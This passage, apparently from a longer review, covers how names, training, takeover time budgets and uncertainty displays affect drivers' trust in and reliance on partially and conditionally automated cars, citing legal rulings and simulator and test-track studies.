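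An administrative law judge heard the case on 21–25 July 2025 and concluded that using "Autopilot" for these driver assistance features was misleading and broke state law. The judge proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. On 16 December, the department adopted the findings but put the suspension of the manufacturing licence on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name, according to the department's account in SCVNews.

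Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026, the department announced that the company had also stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, so there would be no suspension.

Almost five years passed between the first of the disputed advertisements and Tesla's compliance, and people bought cars throughout. The case settled whether the wording was misleading under state law, but not how many drivers it misled or how they drove as a result.

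In 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot and ordered the company to pay $240 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *DMV decides not to suspend Tesla sales in California over deceptive marketing*. The verdict is about responsibility for one crash, so it cannot be used to estimate how names and advertising affect drivers in general.

### Reserved words in Britain and a new name in Europe

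Britain is trying to prevent misleading names. Under section 78 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, businesses may use certain protected terms only to market vehicles that the government has authorised as automated. An automated vehicle is one that can drive itself safely and legally, without human monitoring, for at least part of a journey. The government has consulted on the list of terms and planned to set it out in secondary legislation in 2026.

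A list of words gives companies more certainty than California's approach, where the department had to show that particular claims were misleading. But because a list covers only words, it might have ruled out the name AutonoDrive without affecting the image of the smiling driver with hands behind the head.

Elsewhere in Europe, the name has become an issue in negotiations over approval. In April 2026, Dutch regulators approved a more restrictive version of Full Self-Driving than the American one, but contradicted its name by stating that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving".

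Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that by early October Tesla had begun calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites, while keeping "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its American site. According to TechRadar's *Germany has no problem with Tesla's Full Self-Driving technology*, Germany's transport ministry supports approving the technology but wants the name changed, and "Tesla Assisted Driving" is the proposed replacement.

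The new name is almost certainly an improvement. It matches the German road institute's vocabulary, in which the driver is always responsible during "assisted" driving. But it may be less clear to drivers than to regulators, since Abraham and colleagues found that the word "Assist" left people unsure who was assisting whom.

The change also means that researchers could question European owners and buyers before and after they encounter the new name, and compare them with Americans who still see the old one. Neither Teoh nor Singer and Jenness followed drivers through a real change of name, and the British comparison of Full Self-Driving with and without "(Supervised)" comes from a single survey. Researchers would have to allow for differences between the two versions of the system, because European drivers' expectations might fall simply because the car does less.

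## Can instruction and training correct drivers' expectations?

Advertising can raise drivers' expectations, and a few minutes of instruction can lower them. It is harder to teach drivers which situations are likely to cause problems for the system. There is some evidence that instruction also changes how people drive, but most of it comes from simulators.

### More caution or better judgement?

Instruction might make drivers trust a system less overall, or it might teach them where the system fails. In either case, they will step in more often when the car needs help. To tell the two effects apart, researchers also have to show drivers situations the car can handle.

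Signal detection theory, a statistical method that psychologists use, gives each effect its own number. Let *H* be the share of situations needing a takeover in which the driver steps in, and *F* the share of situations not needing one in which the driver steps in anyway. The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Then:

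*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d′* means the driver is better at telling when the car needs help, which is close to what Lee and See call resolution. A negative *c* means the driver tends to step in whether or not the car needs help.

| Invented driver | Steps in when needed (*H*) | Steps in when not needed (*F*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
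| After becoming more cautious | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 |
| After learning where the system fails | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |

The cautious driver is as safe as the one who learned where the system fails, but now takes over in half of the situations the car could have handled, and may well stop using the system. With partial automation, an unnecessary takeover usually does much less harm than a missed one, so caution alone could still be worth teaching if it lasted.

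### One system, two introductions

An introduction to the automation can change drivers' general trust and their behaviour. In a simulator study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), 40 participants took a 17-minute motorway drive in a car with conditional automation. Drivers given a trust-raising introduction looked away from the road for longer than those given a trust-lowering one. According to DeGuzman's doctoral thesis, *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2023), the trust-raising version made takeovers seem less likely and less critical.

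In the one situation that required a takeover, with a stationary vehicle ahead, the group with the trust-raising introduction took control an average of 1.15 seconds later than the other group. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 35 metres in that time. Six people in the trust-raising group hit the vehicle, and nobody in the other group did. If the groups were equal in size, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

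The experiment compared a trust-raising introduction only with a trust-lowering one, so it is unclear how much the first did harm and how much the second helped. Accounts of the study also differ on which group intervened more in the two situations where taking over was optional, so it is hard to tell whether the more sceptical drivers judged the car more accurately or were just warier of it.

### Trust after a malfunction

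Drivers who know about a system's faults in advance may react less strongly when one occurs. Two German simulator experiments from 2020 tested this during people's first drives with conditional automation.

In the first experiment, 31 people played Tetris while the car overtook other vehicles, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each manoeuvre. For 16 of them, the system malfunctioned halfway through the drive. The car gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Average trust in this group fell from 5.69 to 5.06, but rose to 5.74 after the next overtaking manoeuvre and 5.99 after the last. The final rating was not significantly different from the 5.72 among people who had seen no malfunction.

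Ordinary takeover requests also lowered trust. It recovered after the first request but not after the second, although the drive ended soon afterwards.

In the second experiment, the researchers told about half of the 47 participants beforehand that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors. They also explained how the car would then stop itself, and let this group experience such a stop in a practice drive. The others were told only that the car had a safe mode.

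| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | Before the malfunction | Just after it | After the next manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little advance information (11 people) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Explanation and practice (12 people) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

The drop was statistically significant only in the group with little advance information. This is fairly weak evidence that the explanation prevented it, because the groups were tiny and the researchers tested each group's drop separately instead of comparing the two. The practice may also have helped. However, everyone in the first experiment had also experienced a malfunction during practice, without being told the reason, and trust still fell.

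Hearing about the faults did not significantly lower people's trust before the main drive. This is mildly reassuring for manufacturers worried that disclosing faults will put customers off.

But trust can stay steady without being accurate. The car in these experiments announced its own failure and stopped safely, so people had little reason to trust it less. An unannounced failure would be a harder test. The researchers also analysed only what people said about their trust, not whether they watched the road.

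### What owners learn from the manual

DeGuzman and Birsen Donmez surveyed 102 owners of cars with adaptive cruise control or lane keeping assistance in the United States and Canada between April 2020 and January 2021. They also surveyed 262 people who had never used either system. Owners answered 51% of the questions about their own cruise control correctly. On questions about limits that applied to every car, owners scored 47% and non-users scored 46%.

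Only about half of the owners had read the manual, and those who had were not significantly more likely to be among the better scorers, though some may have read only a few pages. Just 24% of owners knew that adaptive cruise control cannot brake with the car's full force, and eight of the 21 manufacturers did not mention this in their manuals. Ford's manual also omitted a limitation involving stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph.

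Only learning by trial and error had a statistically significant link to better scores. This could easily be due to chance, because the researchers tested about ten ways of learning, and ten independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. Trial and error is also a dangerous way for drivers to learn how a system responds to stopped vehicles.

Drivers can learn the contents of a manual if someone teaches them. In a study by Carney, Gaspar and Horrey, which DeGuzman summarises, newcomers to adaptive cruise control received training based on an owner's manual. Afterwards, they knew more about the system than owners who had used it for six months, and took over faster in a simulator. The owners did better than untrained newcomers.

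The format of instruction seems to make little difference. Noble and colleagues found no significant difference between videos on the car's own screen and the manual in what drivers knew or how long they looked away from the road. In Singer and Jenness's Cadillac experiment, the booklet and the video led to similar behaviour. However, drivers who had watched a live demonstration kept their hands off the wheel for longer.

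### Explaining how the sensors work

Drivers might not need a list of limits if they could work out for themselves what the sensors will miss. Boelhouwer and colleagues tested this idea with people who had never used driver assistance. According to DeGuzman, those who learned how the sensors work and how far they reach were no better at deciding when to take over than those who learned nothing about the system. Boelhouwer's team thought such knowledge was too difficult to apply in fast-changing traffic.

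A more recent Japanese simulator experiment found a small benefit. In it, 55 people new to partial automation received a five-minute briefing that either gave minimal instructions, explained how the system works, or described its limits. After 15 minutes of automated driving, the car ahead braked hard and the system issued a takeover request. The median response time was 2.1 seconds for drivers told how the system works and 2.8 seconds for those told its limits, but the minimal group's median of 2.7 seconds did not differ significantly from either.

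None of the briefings changed how trust developed. Average trust rose from 54 to 68 out of 100 over the session. It ended highest, at 72, among people who had heard about the limits, but the differences between groups could be due to chance. The briefing mentioned rain and fog, but the drive took place in stable conditions, so people may have decided that the warnings did not apply that day.

### Forty-one limits or one responsibility

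DeGuzman and Donmez compared two videos of about eight minutes each. One listed 41 situations in which the adaptive cruise control or lane keeping of a 2021 Toyota Corolla might not work. The other stressed that the driver is responsible and showed only two such situations, a slower car cutting in and lane markings disappearing. It showed each situation twice, first with a driver who was looking at a phone and crashed, then with the same driver watching the road and avoiding the crash.

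Sixty-two Canadians took part, and about half had used both systems. Before and after the video, they watched 16 dashcam clips and said what they would do if the systems were on. In eight of the clips, the driver would need to take over. Sixty participants repeated the test four to nine weeks later.

Neither video was significantly better than the other at improving *d′*. After watching either video, people new to the systems were better at telling when to take over, and they were still better at the follow-up. Experienced users did not improve significantly. Every group watched a video, and everyone saw the same 16 clips each time, so some of the newcomers' improvement may have come from practice. The lack of significant improvement among experienced users is slight evidence against this.

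Both videos made people more likely to say they would take over, whether or not they needed to. Right after the video, the effect was stronger among those who had seen the list of limits, but by the follow-up the two groups no longer differed significantly. Even if participants had remembered the whole list, they might have forgotten parts of it later, because drivers tend to forget limits they never encounter on the road.

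A long list may also put people off or mislead them. Immediately after seeing it, seven of the 16 newcomers (44%) said they were less interested in using the systems, compared with 13% in each of the other groups, though this difference could be due to chance. Two newcomers said they would not use the systems at all. More worryingly, two others said that knowing where the systems fail would make them more comfortable doing something else while using them in any other situation. That would be safe only if the list were complete and the driver noticed every situation on it in time.

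Many people's intentions barely changed after the videos. Beforehand, 61% said they would be more likely to do other tasks while driving with the systems on than with them off. Afterwards, about half still said so.

### Will drivers use the training?

Even a very good course has little overall effect if few owners take it. For example, a hypothetical course that halves drivers' long glances away from the road but reaches only 5% of owners would reduce such glances by 2.5% across all owners. Short messages that reduce them by only 10% but reach 80% of owners would cut the total by 8%.

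The AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) examined how to get drivers to use training without being told to. In focus groups, owners said they learned mainly by trial and error. They wanted easy-to-use, self-paced training and rejected the idea of an in-person demonstration, for example from dealership staff.

The researchers then asked people to drive a 2023 Ford Mustang Mach-E along a 107-mile route and use its partial automation. They told the drivers it was a prototype. Half of the drivers could watch a training video on the car's screen while parked. The other half could play short interactive messages, which the car offered at preset points along the route. Everyone also had a flip-book on the passenger seat. The researchers did not tell anyone to use any of these materials.

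More than 80% of the drivers who had access to the interactive messages completed most or all of them, and most of these drivers seemed to pay attention. Drivers were significantly more likely to report using the messages than the video or the flip-book. This is good evidence against the objection that drivers will not accept instruction, although people may be more cooperative in a study than in everyday driving. The route also had light traffic, and the researchers had chosen safe places for the messages, which would be harder to do on every road.

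The AAA Foundation did not test whether the training worked. Drivers may have completed the messages without learning anything, or learned from them and driven as before.

### Instruction that changes what drivers do

The best evidence that a short lesson can improve drivers' behaviour comes from a simulator study in which DeGuzman and Donmez compared their two approaches with no training. Every driver had an attention monitor that reminded them to watch the road. Even with the monitor, drivers taught about their responsibility took fewer long glances at another task than untrained drivers, and took over sooner when a conflict was developing. Training on the system's limits did not have these benefits.

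This makes sense, because a driver who always watches the road does not have to remember 41 exceptions. But drivers who have just been told that they are responsible may also drive more carefully because researchers are watching. The follow-up after four to nine weeks covered only what people said they would do, so it cannot show that better driving lasts that long.

Knowing that they must watch the road is not enough to make drivers safe. Nearly all the drivers in Singer and Jenness's study knew this, but a sales pitch could still make them expect too much of the car. In a test-track study by Victor and colleagues, which the next section covers, 30% of drivers crashed despite classroom instruction on the system's limits and reminders to watch the road. Many of them had expected the car to deal with the hazard. Drivers therefore need to hear both that they must watch the road and that the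 car may not brake at all.

The most promising instruction is probably a short lesson in the car that shows a crash the system fails to prevent and makes clear that preventing it is the driver's job. The lesson would help less with drivers who already know this and take the risk anyway. A manufacturer whose cars have cabin cameras could test the lesson by giving it to a random half of new owners and comparing how often the two groups look away from the road over the following year.

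## Can drivers take back control in time?

In experiments, drivers who get a clear warning usually start to brake or steer within about three seconds. Researchers mostly recommend giving them longer than that, so a typical driver has time to spare. But drivers who react unusually slowly, or whose car misses a hazard and gives no warning, may not have enough time.

### From the warning to competent control

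A driver who is reading on a phone when a takeover request sounds has to notice the request, look up, put the phone down and get their hands and feet back to the controls. They also have to work out what is happening on the road, decide whether to brake or steer, and do it. These steps overlap, so a driver may be holding the wheel before they understand why the car issued the request.

Takeover time usually runs from the warning, or from when a hazard appears, to the driver's first deliberate input. Many researchers count an input as deliberate if the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10%. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They note that the time drivers need to get physically ready changes little between situations, and suggest that this step is more of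 a reflex. Drivers take longer to understand a complicated scene.

A driver can make a deliberate first input before regaining competent control, such as braking within two seconds without having checked whether a lorry is close behind. Steering also suffers, because people who steer by hand look where they are going and their hands follow, and this link between gaze and hands breaks down when the car steers itself. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers had to avoid an obstacle. Those who took over from automatic steering strayed further sideways and came closer in time to a collision than those who had been steering throughout.

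### How long takeovers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest synthesis, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Because the standard deviation was calculated from averages, it understates how much individual drivers differ.

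Comparisons within the same study are the best guide to what makes takeovers faster or slower, because they hold most other things constant.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
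| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | 0.29 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert with no task (few studies) | 1.19 s slower |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request (few studies) | 1.41 s faster |

A handheld device probably slows takeovers because drivers have to move their arms back to the controls. In a separate experiment, Zhang's team found that this movement took longer than noticing and processing the request. The size of the effect is uncertain, though. In a statistical model that allowed for other differences between conditions, holding a device added only about 0.6 seconds. Zhang and colleagues still recommend against using handheld devices where an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a mounted display instead.

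The overall average of 2.72 seconds may understate how long a first takeover takes, because drivers get faster with practice. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers were not a driver's first. An owner who gets a first urgent request after months of uneventful driving may well take longer.

Age had no consistent effect, even though older people have slower simple reactions. Older drivers may make up for this by driving more cautiously or by getting less absorbed in other tasks.

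### Drivers use the time they have

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, so a slower takeover does not mean that they have become less able. In an experiment at 120 km/h, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers a time budget of either five or seven seconds. According to Liang and colleagues, drivers took over after an average of 2.10 seconds with the shorter budget and 2.89 seconds with the longer one. Drivers with the longer budget therefore used about 0.8 of the two extra seconds before acting and had the other 1.2 seconds left for the manoeuvre.

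Zhang and colleagues list this experiment among those where drivers under pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Drivers with more time can check their mirrors and settle into a proper driving position first. Gold's team found that drivers had poor awareness of the situation even with seven seconds, yet later experiments commonly used that interval.

In situations that are not urgent, such as before a planned motorway exit, drivers can take over when they feel ready. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 people to resume control in such situations. While the car drove, the participants either monitored the system or read a newspaper. Those who were reading took longer to respond, and their times varied more.

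Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control at a simulated 70 mph, according to Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. In 25.7 seconds, a car at that speed travels about 800 metres. The slowest driver could presumably have reacted faster in an emergency, so the 25.7 seconds reflects preference more than ability. But a planned exit is likely to be one of the more common reasons for a takeover, and a car that allowed only seven seconds for it would rush people who had no need to hurry. The researchers advise designers to consider the whole range of times, not just the average, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

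### Seven seconds at 74 mph

Suppose a car travelling at 74 mph, or about 33 metres per second, detects a blocked lane and asks the driver to take over. With a time budget of seven seconds, the obstacle is 231 metres away, and with ten seconds it is 330 metres away. If the car holds its speed until the driver acts, the driver has to stop within the remaining distance.

The average time in the table is the pooled mean from Zhang's team. The fast and slow times are the extremes from an experiment by Melcher and colleagues, whose drivers had ten seconds to take back control. Braking at about 3 m/s² feels firm, and about 8 m/s² is close to an emergency stop on a dry road.

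| Takeover | Distance covered before acting | Left of a 7 s budget (braking needed) | Left of a 10 s budget (braking needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 1.4 s | 46 m | 185 m (2.9 m/s²) | 284 m (1.9 m/s²) |
| Average, 2.7 s | 89 m | 142 m (3.8 m/s²) | 241 m (2.3 m/s²) |
| Slow, 6.7 s | 221 m | 10 m (impossible) | 109 m (5.0 m/s²) |

The slow driver technically takes over within the seven-second budget but still hits the obstacle. Stopping from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*, which uses up *v*/2*a* seconds of the budget. The latest moment at which the driver can start braking is therefore:

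latest takeover time = time budget − *v*/2*a*

Braking at 8 m/s² from 33 m/s uses 2.1 seconds of a seven-second budget, which leaves the driver 4.9 seconds to respond. On a wet road that limits braking to 5 m/s², the driver has 3.7 seconds.

These figures are a little pessimistic. The slow driver might have hurried if given only seven seconds, a driver can sometimes steer round an obstacle, and a car that slows down after making its request gives the driver more time. A buyer comparing conditionally automated cars would therefore need to know how many seconds each one allows, the speed that number applies to, and what the car does in the meantime.

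### How much time is enough?

Researchers have not agreed on whether drivers can take back control in time. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. They calculate that drivers take over in 2.65 seconds on average, which leaves an average of six seconds in the budget. On this view, most of the budget should be a buffer that lets the driver understand the scene and act smoothly.

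This average may partly reflect which budgets the researchers tested. In eight of the eleven experiments in the table, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. If a team tests only four and seven seconds and finds seven better, it has not shown that seven is enough.

Liang's team proposes that as the time budget grows, takeovers first improve and then gradually get worse, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. This is still a hypothesis, and people's preferences differ. The older people in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15.

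The review proposes that the car predict how long its current driver will need, using data such as readings from cameras and sensors in the cabin, and add a buffer. This makes sense for motorway exits and other limits that the car can foresee, since it can request a takeover earlier when the driver is absorbed in a film. It can't help much when something unexpected blocks the road. A car travelling at 33 metres per second whose sensors recognise a stopped vehicle at 150 metres can give at most 4.5 seconds of warning, whatever its prediction about the driver. This is why Zhang's team recommends longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles.

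### When no warning comes

The research described so far mostly concerns requested takeovers, in which the car detects a problem and alerts the driver. With partial automation, the usual danger is a silent failure, in which no alert comes. The driver has to spot the hazard and realise that the car will not deal with it. The driver has only the time between the hazard coming into view and the crash, with no guaranteed minimum.

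Only 34 of the 520 average takeover times in the Zhang meta-analysis come from conditions without a takeover request. Their mean was 2.40 seconds, compared with 2.75 seconds for conditions with a request. But when researchers compared the two within the same study, a request made drivers faster. The overall mean may be lower without a request because most of those drivers were probably supervising a Level 2 system and already watching the road, whereas many of the others were busy with another task.

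A pooled takeover time also leaves out drivers who never respond, and this is a bigger problem when nothing alerts them. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study of malfunctioning partial automation, concludes that people are generally unsuited to monitoring these systems if they must recognise danger by comparing what the car does with what it should do.

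### Drivers who were looking at the object they hit

Drivers do not always act on a hazard they are looking at. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments by researchers at Volvo Cars, in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes before it failed to respond to an object in the lane. The researchers highlight that 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it.

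*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the tests with these 76 drivers. Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a rural test track near Gothenburg, following another car at up to 70 km/h. The automation was partly simulated using a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a person stands in for the machine, and a safety driver sat in the back seat.

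The researchers had told all participants to supervise throughout and to intervene when necessary, such as for an object in the lane. Sixteen people received written instructions and 60 received classroom training. Drivers who looked away too long or too often got a message to watch the road. Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

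The object was either a rubbish bag or an inflatable copy of a stationary car. Drivers could first see it from about 206 metres away, 11 seconds before they would reach it. The car in front then hid it for several seconds before swerving out of the lane, which left the object in full view for the last 2.5 seconds. The participant's car neither braked nor gave a warning.

At 70 km/h, a driver would have to brake hard within about 1.3 seconds of the object coming into full view to stop in time, or else steer round it. Most drivers avoided it. Those who crashed reacted later at every step, and some hit the object without putting their hands on the wheel.

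The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, as intended. But drivers who had to hold the wheel responded no sooner than the others and crashed about as often. The type of object also made little difference to the crash rate, even though a driver might sensibly choose to run over a rubbish bag but probably not a car.

Afterwards, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise, and 77% said they had not realised that they needed to act, or had realised too late. Victor's team calls this an expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the object but assumes that the car has detected it too and will brake.

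Where drivers looked earlier in the drive still mattered. In a further analysis, Tivesten and colleagues found three warning signs during the half-hour before the conflict: paying little visual attention to the road ahead, staring at its centre, and being slow to look up after a reminder. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had shown the first sign. A driver who expects the car to handle a conflict probably watches less carefully beforehand and waits too long to act when one occurs.

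The 28% rate may not hold on ordinary roads, because the automation had worked almost perfectly for half an hour, drivers had little time to react, and people on a test track may assume that the organisers will not let them hit anything. Even so, the result shows that a person can look straight at an obstacle, with their hands on the wheel, and not act.

### Does trust make takeovers slower?

In the Volvo tests, only drivers who reported high trust crashed, and high-trust drivers who did respond generally did so later. However, drivers were asked only after the event how far they had trusted the automation to handle the object. Someone who has just hit an inflatable car has reason to say "I trusted it to stop", both as an honest explanation and as an excuse. A driver who swerved in time may decide that they never trusted the car much. The link between trust and crashing may be real, but measuring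 trust after the event would tend to exaggerate it.

Other studies measured or changed trust before the takeover, and their results conflict:

- In the German experiment described in the section on instruction, drivers given the trust-raising introduction took over later.
- Helldin and colleagues found that drivers who could see how uncertain the system was trusted it less and took over faster. The next section covers displays of this kind.
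- Payre and colleagues proposed that complacency might make high-trust drivers slower, but that practice could reduce the effect.
- Manchon and colleagues found no reliable effect of drivers' initial trust on their takeover times.

A Korean experiment also found no effect. *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025), from Pohang University of Science and Technology and Kwangwoon University, tested 26 students with an average age of 23 in a simulator. After five minutes of practice, including one takeover, they filled in a trust questionnaire. The researchers divided them into higher-trust and lower-trust groups. Each person then responded to four takeover requests, for a broken-down vehicle, roadworks, a motorway exit and a pedestrian crossing the road. Between requests, they tapped circles on a tablet as fast as they could.

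Trust rose over the first three takeovers, by about 1.4 points on a seven-point scale in the lower-trust group and 0.7 in the higher-trust group. Takeover times did not differ significantly between the groups or change significantly over the four requests. People who trusted the car more tended to do better at the tapping task, though the two groups did not differ significantly on it. The correlation is also less certain than it looks, because its reported significance is too strong for 26 separate people, so the analysis probably counted each person several times.

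The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out delays of up to about half a second, in which a car at 74 mph would travel another 15 metres. But this limit comes from comparing all drivers' fourth takeover with their first, which involved a different hazard. It is not an estimate of how much slower high-trust drivers might be than low-trust ones.

It is also unclear whether any participant in this experiment trusted the car too much. The car requested every takeover it needed, so participants would have been right to rely completely on its warnings. The researchers treat trust after the practice session as calibrated, but they did not compare it with a measured failure rate.

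Trust may mainly affect whether drivers notice a problem for themselves, which would explain the conflicting results. When a car issues a loud takeover request, trusting and sceptical drivers both hear it and may respond equally fast. In the German experiment, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the obstacle was visible three seconds before the request, so a sceptical driver who was watching the road could act early. In the Volvo tests, drivers received no request. If this explanation is right, high trust is more dangerous with partial automation than with a conditional system that reliably warns its driver. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by measuring drivers' trust and then exposing the same drivers to both takeover requests and failures without a warning.

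Where drivers look is probably part of the explanation. *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation* reports that high-trust drivers spent more time watching videos unrelated to driving, and that the time drivers spent looking ahead helped predict their performance on a response task.

### Why averages can hide the effect of trust

Most of these studies compare average takeover times, but the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. For example, two groups of 100 drivers might be traveling at 74 mph when the car asks them to take over, seven seconds before a collision. To stop in time, they must start braking within 4.9 seconds. If everyone in the first group takes three seconds, they all stop in time. If 95 people in the second group take two seconds and five take twelve, that group is faster on average, at 2.5 seconds, but has five crashes.

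If high trust made one driver in twenty very slow and left the rest as quick as ever, a small experiment could easily miss the effect. Thirteen high-trust drivers, about half of the Korean sample, would have a 51% chance of including none of the slow ones. Some researchers would also exclude from the average any driver who never responded, which would make the group look faster than it was.

Average takeover times are still useful, since conditions with longer averages also tend to have more spread (a correlation of 0.82 in the meta-analysis). But real accidents may come from much more extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. If 100,000 cars each requested one takeover a week, and one request in 100,000 met a driver who did not wake up, this would happen about 52 times a year. An experiment with a few dozen people would almost certainly never include such a case. Zhang and colleagues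 therefore ask researchers to publish every individual takeover time, so that others can pool the slow ones.

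## Do displays of capability and uncertainty help drivers judge when to rely?

In several experiments, drivers took over more safely when a display showed the automation's level of uncertainty or how close it was to its limits. But in at least two of them, the researchers controlled both the car and the display, so the display was almost certain to be accurate. In a real car, the display can show high confidence when the system is wrong, and it cannot show a hazard the system has not detected.

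### Four things a display can show

Most drivers who crashed in the Volvo tests had expected the car to deal with the object they were looking at. A display could correct such an expectation in several ways, which the table illustrates with a car approaching a stopped van in fog.

| What the display shows | At the stopped van | Mistaken belief it could correct |
|---|---|---|
| What the car perceives | A picture of the lane, with or without the van | "The car has seen what I can see" |
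| How certain the car is | A symbol that changes as the fog thickens | "The car copes equally well everywhere" |
| Why the car acts | The message "Slowing down for fog" | "The car has slowed down for the van" |
| How close the car is to its limits | A scale showing how much of its available braking it is using | "The car can brake as hard as I can" |

These displays give the driver a reason to look up at one moment rather than another, unlike attention alerts, which a later section covers.

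### A triangle that showed the braking limit

Few of the owners in DeGuzman's survey knew that adaptive cruise control cannot brake with the car's full force. Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, tested a display of this limit. Their simulated cruise control could use only a third of the car's braking power.

The display was a yellow shape on a dashboard screen. It moved down as the gap to the car ahead shrank, grew taller as the time to collision fell, and widened as the closing speed rose. The shape was a triangle, like a yield sign, when the driver's car was catching up, and became a trapezoid when the car ahead pulled away. Dashed lines marked the limit of the cruise control's braking power.

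Twenty-four people took part, some with the display and some without. Each made four 20-minute drives, and cruise control was available on two of them. On one of those two, the car ahead sometimes braked harder than the cruise control could. On the other, rain made the sensors fail for up to about five seconds at a time.

In traffic, drivers with the display braked sooner and more consistently, and had no collisions, while the other drivers had five. The collision count is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five would fall in the same group one time in 16 even if each were equally likely in either group. One driver may also have had several of the collisions.

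Drivers with the display made eight of the ten early interventions in traffic, switching off the cruise control before the car ahead braked hardest. But the two groups made almost the same number of very late interventions (16 with the display and 17 without), on average about 1.4 seconds before a collision.

In the rain, the display made no significant difference to how drivers responded to failures. Drivers mostly switched the cruise control off without its help, so they experienced few failures. The display's shape froze when the sensors failed, but it also faded as the rain got heavier, which made the freezing harder to see.

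The drivers could earn a small bonus for keeping an exact distance, and they had up to 44 failures per drive to learn from. Seppelt and Lee think the display might help more when failures are rare, because drivers would otherwise neglect those failures. But drivers might also stop looking at a display that rarely shows anything unusual.

### A face, seven bars and a heartbeat

In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) tested a display that showed when the car was uncertain. Drivers in a simulator did other tasks while the car drove, and in unclear situations some of them saw a simple drawing of an uncertain face on the instrument panel. When the automation failed, these drivers had more time left before a collision than the others. They also seemed to know more about how the automation could fail.

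Helldin and colleagues (2013) displayed uncertainty with seven bars, one for each level. Drivers who saw the bars looked away from the road for longer than drivers who didn't, but still took over faster.

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, examined both the drawbacks and benefits of such a display. In a simulator, 34 people spent 20 minutes in a conditionally automated car on a motorway while doing a visual search task on a tablet. Fog reduced visibility from about 1,000 metres to as little as 90. One group had an animated heartbeat on the instrument panel that sped up from 50 to 140 beats a minute as visibility fell. At the end, in thick fog, the car signalled the driver to take over when it was seven seconds from reaching a stopped vehicle.

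In thicker fog, the group with the heartbeat display trusted the car less, did less of the search task and looked at the road more. The other group's trust did not change with the fog, even though they could see it through the windscreen.

During the takeover, drivers who saw the heartbeat had an average minimum time to collision of 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others, and they swerved less sharply. They did not respond significantly faster, so they probably handled the takeover better because they already knew more about the traffic around them. This fits the results from earlier in the drive, when the researchers paused the simulation to ask about the traffic and these drivers gave better answers.

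This benefit took some effort. Shortly before the takeover, drivers spent 12% of their time looking at the heartbeat. They solved fewer search tasks than the other group even in clear weather, and reported more effort, though their other workload ratings did not differ significantly. Several disliked having to keep checking the display. Seppelt and Lee's drivers, by contrast, answered spoken questions faster when they had the display, but answering did not require vision.

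It is also unclear how much of the heartbeat display's benefit came from conveying uncertainty. The screen flashed red when the heart rate increased, and the rate was at its maximum for 40 seconds before the takeover, so a simple chime at the start of the thick fog might have worked nearly as well. The best evidence for the graded display is that trust and work on the search task changed step by step with visibility.

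Drivers who look away may miss a change on a display that they have to look at directly. *Enhancing user experience and safety in the context of automated driving* (Kunze, 2019) raises this problem and suggests signals that people can notice out of the corner of their eye.

A single heartbeat also cannot show which part of the system is uncertain. In *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving* (2019), the same team showed drivers the uncertainty of separate functions, which should improve what Lee and See call the specificity of trust. In a simulator, less experienced drivers benefited most, but interviews suggested that the extra workload reduced the benefit.

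### When lower trust is a good result

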